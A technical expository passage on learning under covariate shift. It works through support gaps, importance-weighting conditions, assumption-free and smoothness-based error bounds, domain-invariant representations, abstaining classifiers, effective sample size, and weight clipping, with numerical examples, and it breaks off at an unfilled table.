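*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, contains a small example of the problem. Inputs are points in a square, with a horizontal coordinate x₁ and a vertical coordinate x₂, both between −1 and 1. The true label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters evenly, and test points fill the other two. The learner must keep one coordinate and predict the label by comparing that coordinate with a threshold.

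| Quarter | Occurs in | True label | Prediction of "1 if x₂ > 0" | Prediction of "1 if x₁ < 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | Testing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules have zero training error. Unlabelled test inputs do not help to choose between them, since each coordinate taken alone is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both training and testing. Yet the rule on x₂ has a test error of 0 and the rule on x₁ has a test error of 1. (The printed version applies the rule "1 if z > 0" to both coordinates. On x₁, that rule is wrong on every training point and right on every test point, so a learner would choose its reverse.)

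If the true label were instead "1 if x₁ < 0", the training data and the test inputs would not change, but the two test errors would swap. Although the example satisfies the strong assumption that some representation has the same distribution in training and testing and predicts every label perfectly, the learner cannot tell which representation that is.

### What standard reweighting needs

Standard reweighting rests on four conditions, and a different thing goes wrong without each of them.

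- Coverage. Without it, the weighted average converges to J and omits the loss on the uncovered part.
- Either an unchanged labelling rule or some labelled test data. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and testing but every label is reversed, weights computed from the inputs alone all equal one. A classifier with a weighted error of 5% then has a test error of 95%.
- Weights with a finite second moment, meaning that E_tr[w²] is finite. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average over n examples is at most E_tr[w²]/n. Without a finite second moment, the average can still converge to the right value, but its variance may be infinite and the usual confidence intervals unreliable.
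- Consistent weight estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true weights as the samples grow. Otherwise the weighted average can converge to the wrong value even under full coverage.

The last condition can fail even when the weights are small and coverage is complete. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Certify or Refuse* with a problem in which most of the relevant inputs fall into a very large number of small cells, arranged in pairs. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 75% in one cell of each pair and 25% in the other, and one cell has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The test error over the pairs is 62.5% if the error-prone cells have the larger weights and 37.5% if they have the smaller ones. The training error is 50% in both cases.

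Labelled training examples show which cell of a pair is error-prone, and unlabelled test inputs show which is more common at test time. A method needs both kinds of evidence about the same pair to tell the two cases apart, but if there are far more cells than examples, almost no pair has both. Liu and colleagues show that for any sample sizes, one can choose enough cells to make the cases nearly indistinguishable. No method can then reliably certify that a classifier answers at least half of the test inputs with at most half of its answers wrong, even when that is true. Their own method avoids this problem by assuming that the weights are constant within each of a limited number of cells, which are fixed before anyone sees the data.

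Errors in the weights matter less for doubly robust methods, which estimate both the density ratio and a model of the outcomes, then use the ratio to correct the model. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) bounds the excess test risk by a quantity that depends on the product of the two estimates' error rates, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. The density ratio still does not exist for uncovered inputs, so the method cannot correct the outcome model there.

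### An interval for the test error

Even with no assumption about the uncovered labels, the test error lies between J and J + (1 − α), which is 2.5% to 52.5% for the day-only training set. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the equivalent interval for logged actions an analogue of the Manski bounds, which Charles Manski introduced in 1990 for treatment effects. Narrowing this interval requires further assumptions, because each end is the true test error under some labelling of the night photographs. More training data make the estimate of J more precise but leave the interval's width at 1 − α.

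The interval is also too wide to choose between classifiers. The alternative classifier, with errors of 8% by day and 20% by night, has a range of 4% to 54%, which overlaps almost entirely with the first classifier's. Comparing the two directly is more informative, since their errors can differ only on inputs where their predictions differ. The difference in test risk, R(f) − R(g), is therefore within d of J(f) − J(g), where d is the share of test inputs that are uncovered and on which f and g disagree. Unlabelled test inputs are enough to measure this share.

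Suppose that the two classifiers disagree on 10% of night photographs, which is 5% of all test photographs. The first classifier's J is 1.5 points lower, so its test error could be anything from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher than the second's. It is actually 3.5 points higher, at 17.5% against 14%, which is the top of that range. If they disagreed on fewer than 3% of night photographs, the classifier with the lower J would certainly have the lower test error.

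#### Narrowing the interval with smoothness

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the average outcome cannot change too quickly from one input to a similar one. Formally, it is Lipschitz with constant L: between two inputs at distance d, it changes by at most L × d. Applied to a classifier's error rate e(x), the assumption limits the error at an uncovered input x through every covered input x′:

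e(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ e(x) ≤ e(x′) + L · d(x, x′)

The tightest of these limits is the best possible. Uncovered inputs do not tighten each other's limits because, by the triangle inequality, going from x′ to x through another uncovered input is never shorter than going directly. Khan and colleagues can therefore compute the bounds with a simple formula instead of solving a large optimisation problem.

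Suppose that each photograph has a darkness between 0 and 1, that test photographs are spread evenly over this range, and that training includes only darkness up to 0.5. The classifier's error rate is 5% at every darkness in training. If L = 1, meaning that the error rate changes by at most 1 percentage point for each 0.01 change in darkness, the error rate at a darkness of 0.8 is at most 5% + 30% = 35%. Averaging these limits over the uncovered half, and keeping every error rate between 0 and 1, gives an average error rate there of between 0.25% and 30%. The error rate over all test photographs is therefore between about 2.6% and 17.5%.

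| L (largest change in error rate per unit of darkness) | Range for the test error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75% to 11.25% |
| 1 | 2.6% to 17.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% to 29.9% |
| No limit | 2.5% to 52.5% |

If the error rate climbs steadily from 5% at a darkness of 0.5 to 55% at a darkness of 1, it averages 30% at night, and the test error is 17.5%, which is outside the range for L = 0.5. The training data can't show that L = 0.5 is too small, because the error rate is flat over the whole covered range. Khan and colleagues likewise note that, in their own method, the steepest slope in the covered region is only a lower limit on L, because the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere.

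Data can, however, show that L is too small. In a test on yeast data with eight features between 0 and 1, the model fitted to the covered part violated L = 1 in every run with 10,000 samples, and L = 2 in about 90% of runs. It never violated L = 3. But the limit quickly becomes less useful as L grows. With L = 5, the expected outcome can change from 0 to 1 when one feature changes by 0.2, so the expected outcome for one example places no limit on that of another example that far away.

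Khan and colleagues also used 2009 logs from the Yahoo! front page, where articles had been chosen at random. They simulated a logging policy that never showed some articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and evaluated policies that did show them. The missing overlap affected 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points. With L = 1, the intervals for the click rate were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the assumption-free ones. Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what a policy must achieve and then asking how much smoothness that requires. One of the policies, for instance, had a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was no more than 0.5.

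Smoothness is most useful when there are a few meaningful features. With many features, most points are far apart, so the limits become loose. Estimating the limits also takes much more data. For d features, their mean squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), so halving the typical error takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data, or 128 times for five features. Raw images have thousands of pixel values, and a small distance between two images is weak evidence that they show the same thing.

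Monotonicity is an alternative assumption that needs no constant. If the error rate never falls as photographs get darker, it is at least 5% at night. This raises the lower end of the assumption-free range from 2.5% to 5% and leaves the upper end at 52.5%.

Chen and Xia use smoothness differently. They match training inputs to nearby test inputs by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The test error is then at most the training error plus a term for the distance between matched inputs and a term for the difference between their labels, each multiplied by Lipschitz constants. The bound holds for any training and test supports. For a network trained on 60 families of enzymes and tested on 120 others, the bound was mostly just above the actual error, but it was looser on PACS, a set of images in several artistic styles. Estimating the label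 term requires labelled test data, so the method breaks step 1 of the impossibility argument as well as step 2.

### Restricting the set of classifiers

One can also assume that the true rule belongs to a limited set. In Shimodaira's toy problem, someone who knows that the true curve is a cubic can recover it even outside the range of the training inputs. But the training data cannot confirm this assumption, because a rule can follow a cubic in the training support and depart from it elsewhere.

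A well-known bound by Ben-David and colleagues covers the case where the set H of classifiers is limited but may not contain the true rule. For every classifier h in H,

R(h) ≤ training error of h + d_H + λ

Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on training inputs and test inputs. The largest such difference over all pairs is d_H, and estimating it doesn't require test labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in H achieves. Computing it requires test labels, so it is usually unobservable.

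The bound is weak when H is flexible. Suppose H contains every possible classifier and each photograph has one correct label, so λ = 0. Two classifiers can agree on all day photographs and disagree on all night photographs, which gives d_H = 50% for the day-only training set. The bound is then 5% + 50% = 55%, slightly worse than the 52.5% bound that required no assumption about H. A smaller H lowers d_H but may raise λ.

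*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews two impossibility theorems showing that, under covariate shift, neither a small λ nor a small distance between the input distributions is enough by itself for adaptation. When only the distance is small, the error can exceed 1/2 with high probability.

The square shows both failures. If H contains the threshold rules on each coordinate, λ = 0, because the rule on x₂ is always right. But d_H = 1, because the two rules in the table agree on all training points and disagree on all test points. If the learner keeps only x₁, d_H = 0, because x₁ has the same distribution in training and testing. But at every value of x₁ the training label is the opposite of the test label, so any rule's training and test errors add up to 1, and λ = 1. The bound equals 1 either way. Discarding x₂ moves the problem from d_H, which can be estimated from unlabelled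 data, to λ, which also requires test labels.

### Domain-invariant representations

Domain-invariant methods discard information by design. They learn features of the input that predict the training labels well and have nearly the same distribution in training and testing. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one part of the network is trained to predict from the features whether an example came from the training or the test distribution, and the part that computes the features is trained to prevent this. If the discarded information is irrelevant to the label, uncovered inputs can become covered because they end up with the same features as training inputs.

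The standard example of success is transfer from MNIST, a dataset of plain handwritten digits, to MNIST-M, which blends the digits with colour photographs. A full-colour image has zero probability under the MNIST distribution, so coverage fails completely for the raw images. According to figures Johansson and colleagues collected from earlier work, accuracy on MNIST-M is above 55% with MNIST training alone, above 80% with unlabelled MNIST-M images added, and above 95% with labelled ones. The unlabelled images help a lot because a digit's shape is enough to identify it, whatever the background.

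The first objection is that the method doesn't check which information is irrelevant. In the square, the horizontal coordinate is perfectly invariant but leads to an error on every test point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the features that distinguish training from test data may also carry information about the label, and that matching the input distributions cannot create labels where the training data have none.

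The covariate shift assumption can hold for the inputs but fail for their features. If several inputs share the same features z, then p(y|z) averages p(y|x) over those inputs, so it can change between training and testing when the mixture of inputs changes. An invertible representation avoids this because it never merges inputs, but for the same reason it cannot turn an uncovered input into a covered one. A representation must therefore discard some information to improve coverage.

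Matching feature distributions can also fail when class frequencies differ. Suppose that the training set contains all ten digits equally often, the test set lacks the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the features have the same distribution in both. A classifier that labels every training image correctly predicts 0, 1 or 2 for 30% of them. Because its predictions depend only on the features, it wrongly predicts those digits for 30% of the test images too. Coverage is complete in this case, and training on the MNIST images alone should do well.

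Johansson and colleagues ran this kind of experiment, removing more and more digits from the test set. When both sets came from MNIST, DANN did steadily worse as their class frequencies became more different. In the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, it helped while the frequencies were similar, but eventually did no better than training on MNIST alone. When they kept DANN's features and refitted only the final classifier to test labels, accuracy was almost as good as with full training on test labels. The features therefore still contained information about the digits, but the matching had put test digits in regions that the original classifier assigned to other digits.

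### Measuring missing support

Johansson and colleagues conclude that a method should measure the lack of support, since differences in frequency do no harm when coverage is complete. They count an input as poorly supported if its training density is below a threshold ε and its test density is at least as high as its training density. The support sufficiency divergence, d_supp, is the test probability of these inputs minus their training probability. For a representation z and a loss between 0 and M, their bound is

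R ≤ E_tr[w_ε(z) · ℓ] + M · d_supp + η

The weight w_ε is the usual density ratio where the training density is at least ε, and 1 elsewhere. The term η is the loss due to information the representation discards. It is zero if the representation is invertible.

The photograph example shows how this differs from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose ε is small, the classifier uses the original photographs (so η = 0), and H again contains every classifier.

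| Training photographs | True test error | Bound from missing support | Bound from d_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% day, 20% night | 17.5% | 17.5% | 10% + 30% = 40% |
| 100% day | 17.5% | 2.5% + 50% = 52.5% | 5% + 50% = 55% |

When coverage holds, d_supp is zero and the bound is the ordinary reweighted error, which is exact here. When night photographs are missing, the bound equals the upper end of the assumption-free interval. A distance between densities can rank two problems in the wrong order. Johansson and colleagues constructed one problem with complete coverage and one with a large gap, and a standard kernel distance was smaller for the problem with the gap. Their divergence was 0 for the problem with complete coverage and 0.33 for the other.

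If the supports are disjoint, however, the bound is at least M and gives no information unless one adds an assumption about how the loss behaves outside the training support. A low threshold ε allows large weights, while a high one counts more inputs as poorly supported. Like λ, η is unobservable. In the square, a learner that keeps only x₁ has a weighted training error of 0 and d_supp = 0, so η accounts for the entire test error of 1. The support-based bound is a clear improvement when the features are nearly invertible and coverage is partial, but it cannot be used to detect when a representation has discarded information that the test labels depend on.

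### Abstaining on uncovered inputs

All of these methods make a prediction for every input, but a selective classifier may abstain on some. If it abstains on every uncovered input, J is the share of all test inputs that it misclassifies. For example, when the training set contains only day photographs, a classifier that abstains on night photographs classifies half of the test photographs. It misclassifies 2.5% of all test photographs, which is 5% of those it classifies.

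The practical problem is deciding which inputs to reject. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. For every pair of distributions, the share of training inputs that the classifier would reject plus the share of test inputs that it accepts and mislabels must be small. The definition limits rejections on training inputs rather than on test inputs because no method could guarantee rejecting few test inputs when most of them may be uncovered.

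Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses unlabelled test inputs and a fixed set of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training data.
2. Search the set for another classifier that agrees with h on almost all training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the inputs that remain until no such classifier exists.

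Step 2 turns the impossibility argument into a procedure by looking for the second labelling rule. In the square, the rules "1 if x₂ > 0" and "1 if x₁ < 0" agree on every training point and disagree on every test point. Rejectron starts with one, finds the other, and rejects the whole test set. This is correct because the data give no reason to prefer either rule.

The guarantee requires that the true rule belong to the set and stay the same at test time, and that the set have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. With VC dimension d and n examples, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n), more slowly than the d/n of learning without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable. The method would fail with networks that can fit almost any labels, because step 2 could always find one that agrees with h on all training images and disagrees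 on all test images. Rejectron would then reject everything, including covered inputs.

The share of test inputs rejected is at most the share of training inputs rejected plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. This distance is 50% for the day-only training set. It is 100% when the supports are disjoint, which makes the limit uninformative. In a small experiment, a simplified version of the method was trained on only lower-case handwritten letters and tested on both cases. It chose its rejections without using training labels, had high accuracy, and rejected mostly capital letters.

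Rejectron also needs a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrary labelled data, which can be slow. Kalai and Kanade replace this routine with a learner that only has to handle one kind of noise, and show that PQ learning is equivalent to that problem. A coarser option is testable distribution shift learning, in which an algorithm either accepts or rejects the whole test set. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) recounts that this approach has led to efficient algorithms for classifiers with a flat boundary, provided that the training distribution has a convenient known shape. In a mixed set of photographs, however, the night photographs could cause the algorithm to reject the day photographs too.

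Abstaining also changes the quantity being estimated. In causal inference, where coverage is called positivity, researchers often exclude or down-weight people who had little or no chance of receiving a treatment. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, study such weights for treatments over several periods. Their weighted effect applies to a reweighted population and does not correspond to any intervention that could be carried out. If the groups under the two treatments do not overlap enough, the quantity that the data identify falls to zero even when the true effect is not zero, much as J does when the supports are disjoint.

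Users often need a minimum number of answers, which limits how much abstaining can help. Suppose that a classifier must answer at least a share β of test inputs, with at most a share r of its answers wrong. If it answers exactly β, at most rβ can be uncovered inputs, because every answer on those might be wrong. At least (1 − r)β must then be covered inputs, which make up only α of the test distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that if α is less than (1 − r)β, no valid method can guarantee both conditions, even with a small permitted probability of error and however large the samples. If users want answers to 80% of photographs with at most 10% of them wrong, α must be at least 72%. The day-only training set has an α of 50%. Under that error limit, the classifier could answer at most 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of photographs if it made no errors by day, and only 52.8% with its actual 5% error by day.

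The rejections may also fall mainly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces. These have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. A selective classifier would make fewer errors by refusing to answer for many dark-skinned people, which can also be harmful. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting a more diverse training sample, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

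## Inputs that are rare in training rather than absent

Suppose night photographs make up 1 in 1,000 training photographs, rather than none, and still make up half of the test photographs. Coverage holds, so J(f) = R(f) for every classifier, and the impossibility argument no longer applies. A night photograph has weight 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and a day photograph has weight about 0.5. The classifier that mislabels 5% of day and 30% of night photographs has a reweighted objective of exactly 17.5%, which is its true test error.

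However, a finite sample may include no night scenes. For 1,000 training photographs, the chance of this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. As with the day-only training set, the weighted error is then about 2.5%, and reweighting selects the classifier that is worse at test time.

Samples that do include night photographs also give bad estimates. Every mislabelled night photograph adds 500/1,000, or 50 percentage points, to the weighted error, and a sample has 0.3 of them on average. About 74% of samples have none and a weighted error close to 2.5%, 22% have one and an error close to 52.5%, and 4% have more and an error above 100%. The average over all samples is 17.5%, but almost no single sample gives an estimate near that.

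Dividing every weight by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate below 100%. But if the sample has one night photograph, that photograph still has half the total weight.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. For weights that average one, it is

n_eff = n / E_tr[w²]

Suppose the losses have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights. For given weights, the weighted average (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i has variance s² Σ w_i² / n², which is about s² E_tr[w²] / n. An unweighted average of m losses has variance s²/m, so the two variances are about equal when m = n / E_tr[w²].

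In the photograph example, the mean squared weight is 0.001 × 500² + 0.999 × 0.5² ≈ 250, so 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of about 4. Even this is optimistic because it assumes the losses are unrelated to the weights, whereas the classifier makes more errors on the photographs with huge weights. The standard deviation of its weighted error is about 27 percentage points, roughly the same as with two labelled test photographs.

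The effective sample size can also be misleading when computed from the sample itself, as (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². If the sample has no night photographs, all the weights are equal and the formula gives 1,000, the maximum possible value. This happens in the 37% of samples that miss half of the test distribution. The average of the true weights would reveal the gap, but estimators such as KLIEP constrain the average of their estimated weights to one.

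### Two bell curves with identical supports

Coverage can be thin without any distinct group like the night photographs. Let training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and test inputs one with mean 0 and variance σ². Both densities are positive everywhere, so the supports are identical for every σ. The weight is

w(x) = (1/σ) · exp(x²/2 − x²/(2σ²))

If σ² is at most 1, the weight never exceeds 1/σ. If σ² is larger, the weight grows without limit as x moves away from 0. Its mean square is

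E_tr[w²] = ∫ p_te² / p_tr dx = (1/(σ²√(2π))) ∫ exp(−x²(1/σ² − 1/2)) dx = 1 / (σ√(2 − σ²))

The integral is finite only if 1/σ² > 1/2, so the mean squared weight is infinite when σ² ≥ 2. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives the same condition for normal distributions with any means: the training standard deviation must be greater than the test standard deviation divided by √2.

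At σ² = 1.5 the mean squared weight is 1.155, so weighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly. But if the input has several independent dimensions with the same mismatch in each, the weights multiply across dimensions, and so do their mean squares.

| Dimensions | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.155 | 866 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 237 |
| 50 | 1,330 | 0.75 |
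| 100 | 1.8 million | 0.0006 |

Bounded weights do not prevent this. The formula gives the same value for σ² = 0.5 as for σ² = 1.5, so the table also applies to a test distribution narrower than the training distribution, where the weight in one dimension is at most 1.41.

Conversely, unbounded weights can be harmless. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, takes two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by 0.05. The ratio of their densities has no upper limit, but the very large weights occur only where both distributions have almost no probability. The mean squared weight is exp(0.05²), or about 1.003.

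Cortes, Mansour and Mohri also describe a case that is harder than it looks, in which the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in testing. About 1 in 1,000 training inputs is more than 3.3 from the centre, compared with 74% of test inputs. The weight is 0.1 at the centre and 22 at a distance of 3.3, and it rises steeply beyond that. A few extreme training inputs therefore determine which classifier has the lowest weighted loss.

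They tested this in two dimensions. The training and test distributions were each an equal mixture of two bell-shaped clusters, with one cluster centre in common, and the classifiers were lines tangent to a circle around that centre. When the training clusters had 0.75 times the standard deviation of the test clusters, just above the limit of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, weighted training converged fairly quickly. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples and varied widely between runs.

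### Learning bounds for weighted training

Training compares many classifiers on the same sample, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. Write Ĵ(f) for the weighted average loss of f over n training examples. Cortes and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the weights are exactly right and that their mean square is finite. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the set satisfies

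R(f) ≤ Ĵ(f) + 2^(5/4) · √E_tr[w²] · ( (p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8)

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. The maximum weight does not appear in the bound. The bound shrinks with n more slowly than the usual 1/√n. If the mean squared weight grows by a factor of K, keeping the last term the same size takes about K^(4/3) times as much data, ignoring the logarithm. For the rare night photographs, K = 250, which means about 1,600 times as much data.

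If the weights never exceed M and the set contains only N classifiers, the rate improves to 1/√n:

R(f) ≤ Ĵ(f) + 2M·log(N/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_tr[w²] · log(N/δ) / n )

With two classifiers, a million photographs and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.4 percentage points when night photographs are rare and 0.3 points when the training and test distributions are the same. The 4.4-point margin is wider than the 3.5-point difference between the two classifiers in the example. It is also conservative, since the standard deviation of the weighted error is only 0.9 points with a million photographs.

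Some dependence on the squared weights is unavoidable. Cortes and colleagues prove that, with a small fixed probability, the largest gap between R and Ĵ over the set is at least √((E_tr[w²] − 1)/(4n)), provided the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough and the set contains a classifier that is always wrong.

Learning can still be possible when the weights have an infinite mean square. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove bounds that need only a finite mean of w^k for some k above 1, after finding earlier proofs incorrect or incomplete. In the bell-curve example, that mean is finite if σ² is less than k/(k − 1), so k = 1.5 allows test variances below 3, compared with below 2 for the mean square.

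### Clipping the weights

The most common repair replaces w with min(w, B) for some cap B. The expected weighted loss is then J_B(f) = E_tr[min(w, B) · ℓ], and the discarded weight is

Δ_B = E_tr[(w − B)⁺]

where (w − B)⁺ is the part of the weight above the cap, or zero if there is none. For a loss between 0 and 1, the test risk lies between J_B and J_B + Δ_B. This is the same interval as for missing support, with Δ_B in place of 1 − α. Clipping therefore turns part of a thinly covered region into an uncovered one, in exchange for a more precise estimate of the rest.

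| Cap B | Expected weighted error | Discarded weight Δ_B | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.5% | 40% | 35 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 49% | 743 |

No cap works well here, because all the rare test inputs have the same weight. Reducing Δ_B to 5% requires a cap of 450, which hardly lowers the variance. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives a two-outcome example with the same structure and shows that the cap needed for any fixed Δ_B below one half grows without limit as the rare outcome's training probability approaches zero.

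Clipping does better when the weights tail off gradually. In another of their examples, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the weight is 1/(2√x). The mean squared weight is infinite, but Δ_B is only 1/(4B). A cap of B = 5 discards 5% of the test probability and reduces the mean squared weight to about 1.4.

Cortes and colleagues tried clipping on the version of their two-dimensional problem where weighted training works. Clipping had no effect until the cap reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors. As an alternative, they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave every example its group's average weight. The number of groups can range from one, which is equivalent to no weighting, to one per example, which is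 full weighting. When they chose the number by cross-validation, this method learned faster than plain weighting.

#### Clipping in conformal prediction

Wang and Goel apply clipping to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels for each input, designed to contain the true label at a chosen rate such as 80%. The method scores how badly each possible label fits the input and includes every label that scores below a threshold. For a rate of 80%, the threshold is usually the 80th percentile of the true labels' scores in a labelled calibration sample. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight the calibration examples when computing this percentile, but a single large weight can then determine the threshold.

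In their main example, training inputs are spread evenly over a cube, as are 90% of test inputs. The other 10% fall in a small corner, which we can take to have 1/10,000 of the volume. The weight is then about 1,001 in the corner and 0.9 elsewhere. The score is the input's distance from the corner point, and the target coverage is 90%. With 100 calibration examples, there is about a 1% chance that one falls in the corner. If one does, it carries about 92% of the total weight, so its small score becomes the threshold. The prediction sets then contain the true label for only about 10% of test inputs.

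Estimating the weights adds a second problem. In the same example, if the training and test samples are the same size, within a certain range, there is at least a 23% chance that the test sample includes points from the corner and the training sample does not. LSIF then gives the corner the largest available weight, as it does when the training data has no night photographs.

Wang and Goel's method has three steps:

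1. Fit the weights with LSIF, but only among functions already capped at B.
2. Estimate Δ_B as one minus the average capped weight over training inputs.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the target rate raised by this estimate, plus a small margin for estimation error.

If the true weight function is among those considered, the rate at which the sets contain the true label is at least the original target and exceeds it by at most 2Δ_B plus error terms. The number of calibration examples needed grows with B² but doesn't depend on the mean squared weight or the mean of any higher power of the weight. However, the sets are larger. For the rare night photographs, a cap of 10 would raise a target of 80% to 129%, so the sets would have to contain every label.

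In a test on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap wildlife photographs, the calibration and test photographs came from different locations. Over 30 trials with a coverage target of 80%, unweighted conformal prediction fell well short on average. Weighting came close on average with or without clipping, and clipped weighting varied least between trials, but capping the weights at 40 or 80 led to a clear shortfall.

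The results were less favourable on data about crime rates in US communities. When the shift was in the Black share of the population, only unclipped weighting and clipping with a high cap avoided a large shortfall. Wang and Goel suggest that the weight functions they considered could not express this shift. The best cap also rises with the amount of data, so no single cap suits every sample size.

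### Relative weights

Relative weights limit large values smoothly. They compare the test density with a mixture of the test and training densities:

w_η(x) = p_te(x) / (η p_te(x) + (1 − η) p_tr(x)) = w(x) / (η w(x) + 1 − η)

The mixing share η lies between 0 and 1, and w_η never exceeds 1/η. For η = 0.5, the weight of a night photograph falls from 500 to about 2.0, while that of a day photograph rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A night photograph then counts 3 times as much as a day photograph, instead of about 1,000 times. Dividing by the average weight gives a weighted error of 5.07%, compared with an unweighted training error of 5.03% and a test error of 17.5%, so the correction has almost disappeared. Lowering η to 0.01 raises the weight of a night photograph to 83 and the weighted error to 8.6%, but also increases the variance.

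The bias arises because the relative weights are applied only to losses from the training distribution. These weights are correct for averages over the mixture of the training and test distributions, and estimating such an average requires adding labelled test data to the training sample.

One can also use relative weights only as an intermediate step. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, do this because the smooth functions of their kernel method are all bounded, so none of them can equal an unbounded weight. They estimate w_η from unlabelled inputs, cut the estimate off just below 1/η, and convert it back:

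w = (1 − η) w_η / (1 − η w_η)

The cut-off caps the final weights at D, a value chosen according to the sample size. The conversion removes the bias of relative weights, but it magnifies errors in relative weights near their upper limit. With η = 0.5, a relative weight of 1.996 converts to about 500, while 1.9 converts to 19, so underestimating the relative weight by 5% makes the final weight 26 times too small.

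Liu, Fan and colleagues nevertheless prove optimal or near-optimal convergence rates for the weights and for the regression that uses them. They assume that the relative weight is smooth, that w has a finite moment of order greater than 2, and that the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough with the number of labelled ones. The second condition holds, for example, when training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and test inputs have density −log x. The weight is then infinite at 0, but its mean square is 2.

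Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, use a nearest-neighbour method that avoids estimating densities. They assign each test input to the closest training input and weight each training input by how many test inputs it receives. Their theory still assumes coverage. If the training set had one night photograph among 1,000, and night scenes resembled each other more than day scenes, that photograph would receive essentially all the test night photographs and its weight would again be about 500.

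### When no weighting is nearly optimal

If the model can express the true rule, one option is to drop the weights. Shimodaira's large-sample result supports this, and Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, show how much error thin coverage adds in a finite sample. They study kernel ridge regression, which chooses a function by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the function's squared norm, a measure of its roughness. They assume covariate shift, a true function among the candidates, and weights no larger than M.

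Take the simplest case, in which D coefficients determine the function, as in linear regression. With noise variance s², the unweighted fit has an average squared distance from the true function, over test inputs, of at most a constant times

s² · M · D · log n / n

No method can guarantee an error below a constant times s² M D / n over all problems with weights up to M. The unweighted fit is therefore optimal apart from a factor of log n, and it doesn't need the weights. But its worst-case error still grows with M. Every region has at least 1/M as much probability in training as in testing, so in the worst case n training examples are about as informative as n/M test examples. With a maximum weight of 500, a million training examples are about as informative as 2,000 test examples.

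The choice of estimator matters more under shift than without it. Ridge regression penalises the norm of the fitted function. One can instead minimise the training error over functions whose norm is no larger than the true function's. The two methods are equally good without shift, but Ma and colleagues construct shifted problems in which the second is much worse, because the function that best fits the training inputs within this limit can be far from the true function on the test inputs. If M grows as n^(2/3), the worst-case error of the second method never falls below a fixed constant, whereas that of ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9).

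If the weights are unbounded but have a finite mean square V², the proof for the unweighted fit no longer works. Ma and colleagues instead use weights clipped at √(n V²) and obtain nearly the same rate, with V² in place of M and extra logarithmic factors. The cap grows with n, so the bias from clipping vanishes as n increases. For the rare night photographs, the cap is about 500 at n = 1,000 and higher for larger samples, so it would not clip their weight.

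*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends these results to other losses, including those used for classification. It finds that the unweighted fit is optimal when the weights are bounded but suboptimal when only their mean square is finite. Both papers' case for leaving out the weights assumes, as Shimodaira's result does, that the true function belongs to the chosen set. Deep networks are a separate case because they may ignore weights even where training examples are plentiful.

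### What more training data can fix

When test inputs are rare in training, collecting more data from the same training distribution solves the problem, although the amount needed may be impractical. The table compares a training distribution with 0.1% night photographs to one with none, for the classifier with 17.5% test error.

| Training photographs | 0.1% night: weighted error, mean ± standard deviation | No night: weighted error, mean |
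|---|---|---|
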